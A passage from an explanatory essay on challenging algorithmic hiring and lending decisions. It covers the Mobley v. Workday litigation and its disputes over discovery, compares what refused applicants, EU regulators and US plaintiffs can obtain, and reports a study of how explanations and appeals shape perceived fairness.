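The best-known attempt to do this is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Workday says the claims are false (ITPro, *'The claims in the suit are false'*).

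In March 2026, the plaintiffs supported a claim of disability discrimination by alleging that the tools used data such as medical leave and gaps in employment (HR Dive, 2026). The alleged practice closely resembles the invented lender's treatment of career breaks.

In June, Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to the amended complaint. She also rejected its argument that California's anti-discrimination laws do not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 6 July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings decide which claims can continue, but do not establish that the tools discriminated.

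To prove that, the plaintiffs need data on applicants, and they have had trouble getting it. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on three kinds of evidence, as described by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*:

- Workday can withhold data from its own bias tests. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applies.
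- Workday does not have to produce its customers' applicant records, because it has no legal right to demand them from those customers.
- Workday must hand over the workforce reports it files with the government as an employer, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

The plaintiffs can subpoena applicant records from employers, but some employers they approached told them to get the data from Workday. The standard federal workforce report, EEO-1, is a poor substitute for these records because it counts a company's employees by job category, race and sex, and omits age and the people a tool rejected.

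The privilege ruling also affects how companies test their models. Beeler rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Workday could not keep its bias test results secret after publicising the testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's blog, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep this protection. A company can therefore reassure customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who believe they were harmed.

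CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) recommends that employers negotiate access to their applicants' scores and to any bias tests before signing a vendor contract. That access would help employers check the tools they use, but it would also give them evidence that a court might order them to produce.

### What each party can obtain

European data protection authorities have wider access than a private plaintiff because the GDPR lets them demand all the personal data and other information they need for their work.

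| Evidence | Refused applicant | EU data protection authority | Plaintiff in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own data and the reasons for refusal | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| The model's formula | Not necessarily | Yes, if needed | Often, with limits on who may see it |
| Other applicants' records | No | Yes, if needed | From whoever controls them |
| The company's own bias tests | No | Generally, if needed | Not if they are privileged |

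None of them can obtain information that nobody recorded. If the hypothetical lender never asked for its applicants' sex, even an authority with access to every file would have to estimate it, for example from first names. In the US, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about sex or race, except for home loans and certain self-tests.

A data protection authority may find that an explanation was false without deciding whether the model discriminated, which may be a matter for an equality body or another court. The two questions are still connected, because the Court of Justice describes the right of access as a way for people to check that a company is using their data lawfully. An applicant could argue that discriminatory use is unlawful and ask an authority to examine the comparison data on that basis.

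### Does the ability to contest a decision make it seem fairer?

EU law combines explanations, human intervention and a right to contest decisions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how each of these affects people's opinion of a lender. The 267 participants read about Kim, whose application for a home or holiday loan an AI system had rejected. The researchers randomly varied three features of the process:

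- Some participants learned how much each input had counted and what would have led to approval.
- Some learned that a bank employee checks decisions when the system's confidence is low.
- Kim had no appeal, could object and add information, or could ask a new person to decide the case again.

Participants rated the process on scales from −3 to 3. Explanations improved their ratings of the information Kim received, and a right to appeal improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating. The researchers had expected explanations to change how much a right to appeal affected ratings, but found no sign of this.

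Appeals mainly convinced people that mistakes could be corrected. They did much less to convince them that Kim had a say:

| Option | Kim could express a view | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by another person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

All six averages are negative, so even with an appeal, participants tended to disagree that Kim had a voice or any influence.

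The experiment measured opinions about an invented case. Nobody appealed, and the system had no known bias, so the experiment did not test whether appeals correct discrimination. Yurrita and colleagues had also removed gender and marital status from the inputs because they are legally protected characteristics. Participants generally considered the remaining inputs fair, although these included date of birth and number of dependants, which could disadvantage people because of their age or, indirectly, their sex. People who see only a list of inputs may not think of such effects.

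In a preliminary survey of 58 people, 28 said they would want to contest the factors in the decision or their weights, and ten objected to the use of AI at all. An ordinary appeal addresses neither objection, because it reconsiders one application under the same rule.

### When feedback holds an organisation to account

The invented lender shows that appeals can reverse individual refusals without changing the formula behind them. If ten of every 58 refused women appeal, five succeed, and no men appeal, women's approval rate rises from 42% to 47%, and the demographic parity ratio from 0.70 to 0.78. But the formula still deducts 10 points for a career break, so next year's applicants will also have to appeal, and those who don't know they can will be refused.

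Complaints can lead to corrections in the model only if someone has a duty to answer them. The lender must also record them in a way that allows comparison, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice that most complaints about career breaks come from women. The record has to reach someone with the power to change the model. The lender also has to publish what it found and did, or nobody outside the lender can tell whether the change worked.

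Existing procedures meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Procedure | Duty to answer | Record | Power to change the model | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal notice | Reasons only | Lender keeps the application for 25 months | None | No |
| EU review of a loan decision | Explanation and review | Lender's files | Reviewer may have power only over the decision | No |
| Regulator's investigation | Yes | Yes | Through an order or settlement | Often |
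| Lawsuit | Yes | Court file | Through a court order or settlement | Rulings usually, settlements not always |

The most powerful procedures are also the slowest. Mobley's lawsuit is in its fourth year, and the parties have spent much of 2026 arguing about who has to produce the data. A lender that wanted to look for a harmful deduction could find it much sooner by reviewing its complaints every month.

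Critics object that public consultation without such power merely legitimises a system. An organisation can invite people to comment, ignore their main objection and then cite their involvement as evidence of fairness. Yurrita and colleagues' results give this some support. A right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer to people who had no evidence that any appeal would succeed, so a company could improve its reputation with an appeals process that rarely changes a decision.

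Consultation can have some effect even when the body consulted has no power, as when Amsterdam removed age from its welfare model. But the city chose which of the Participation Council's objections to act on, and the Council could not make it justify that choice. Even without giving the Council a veto, a duty to publish a reasoned reply to each recommendation would have forced the city to defend the project in public before the pilot, when elected councillors could still have stopped it.
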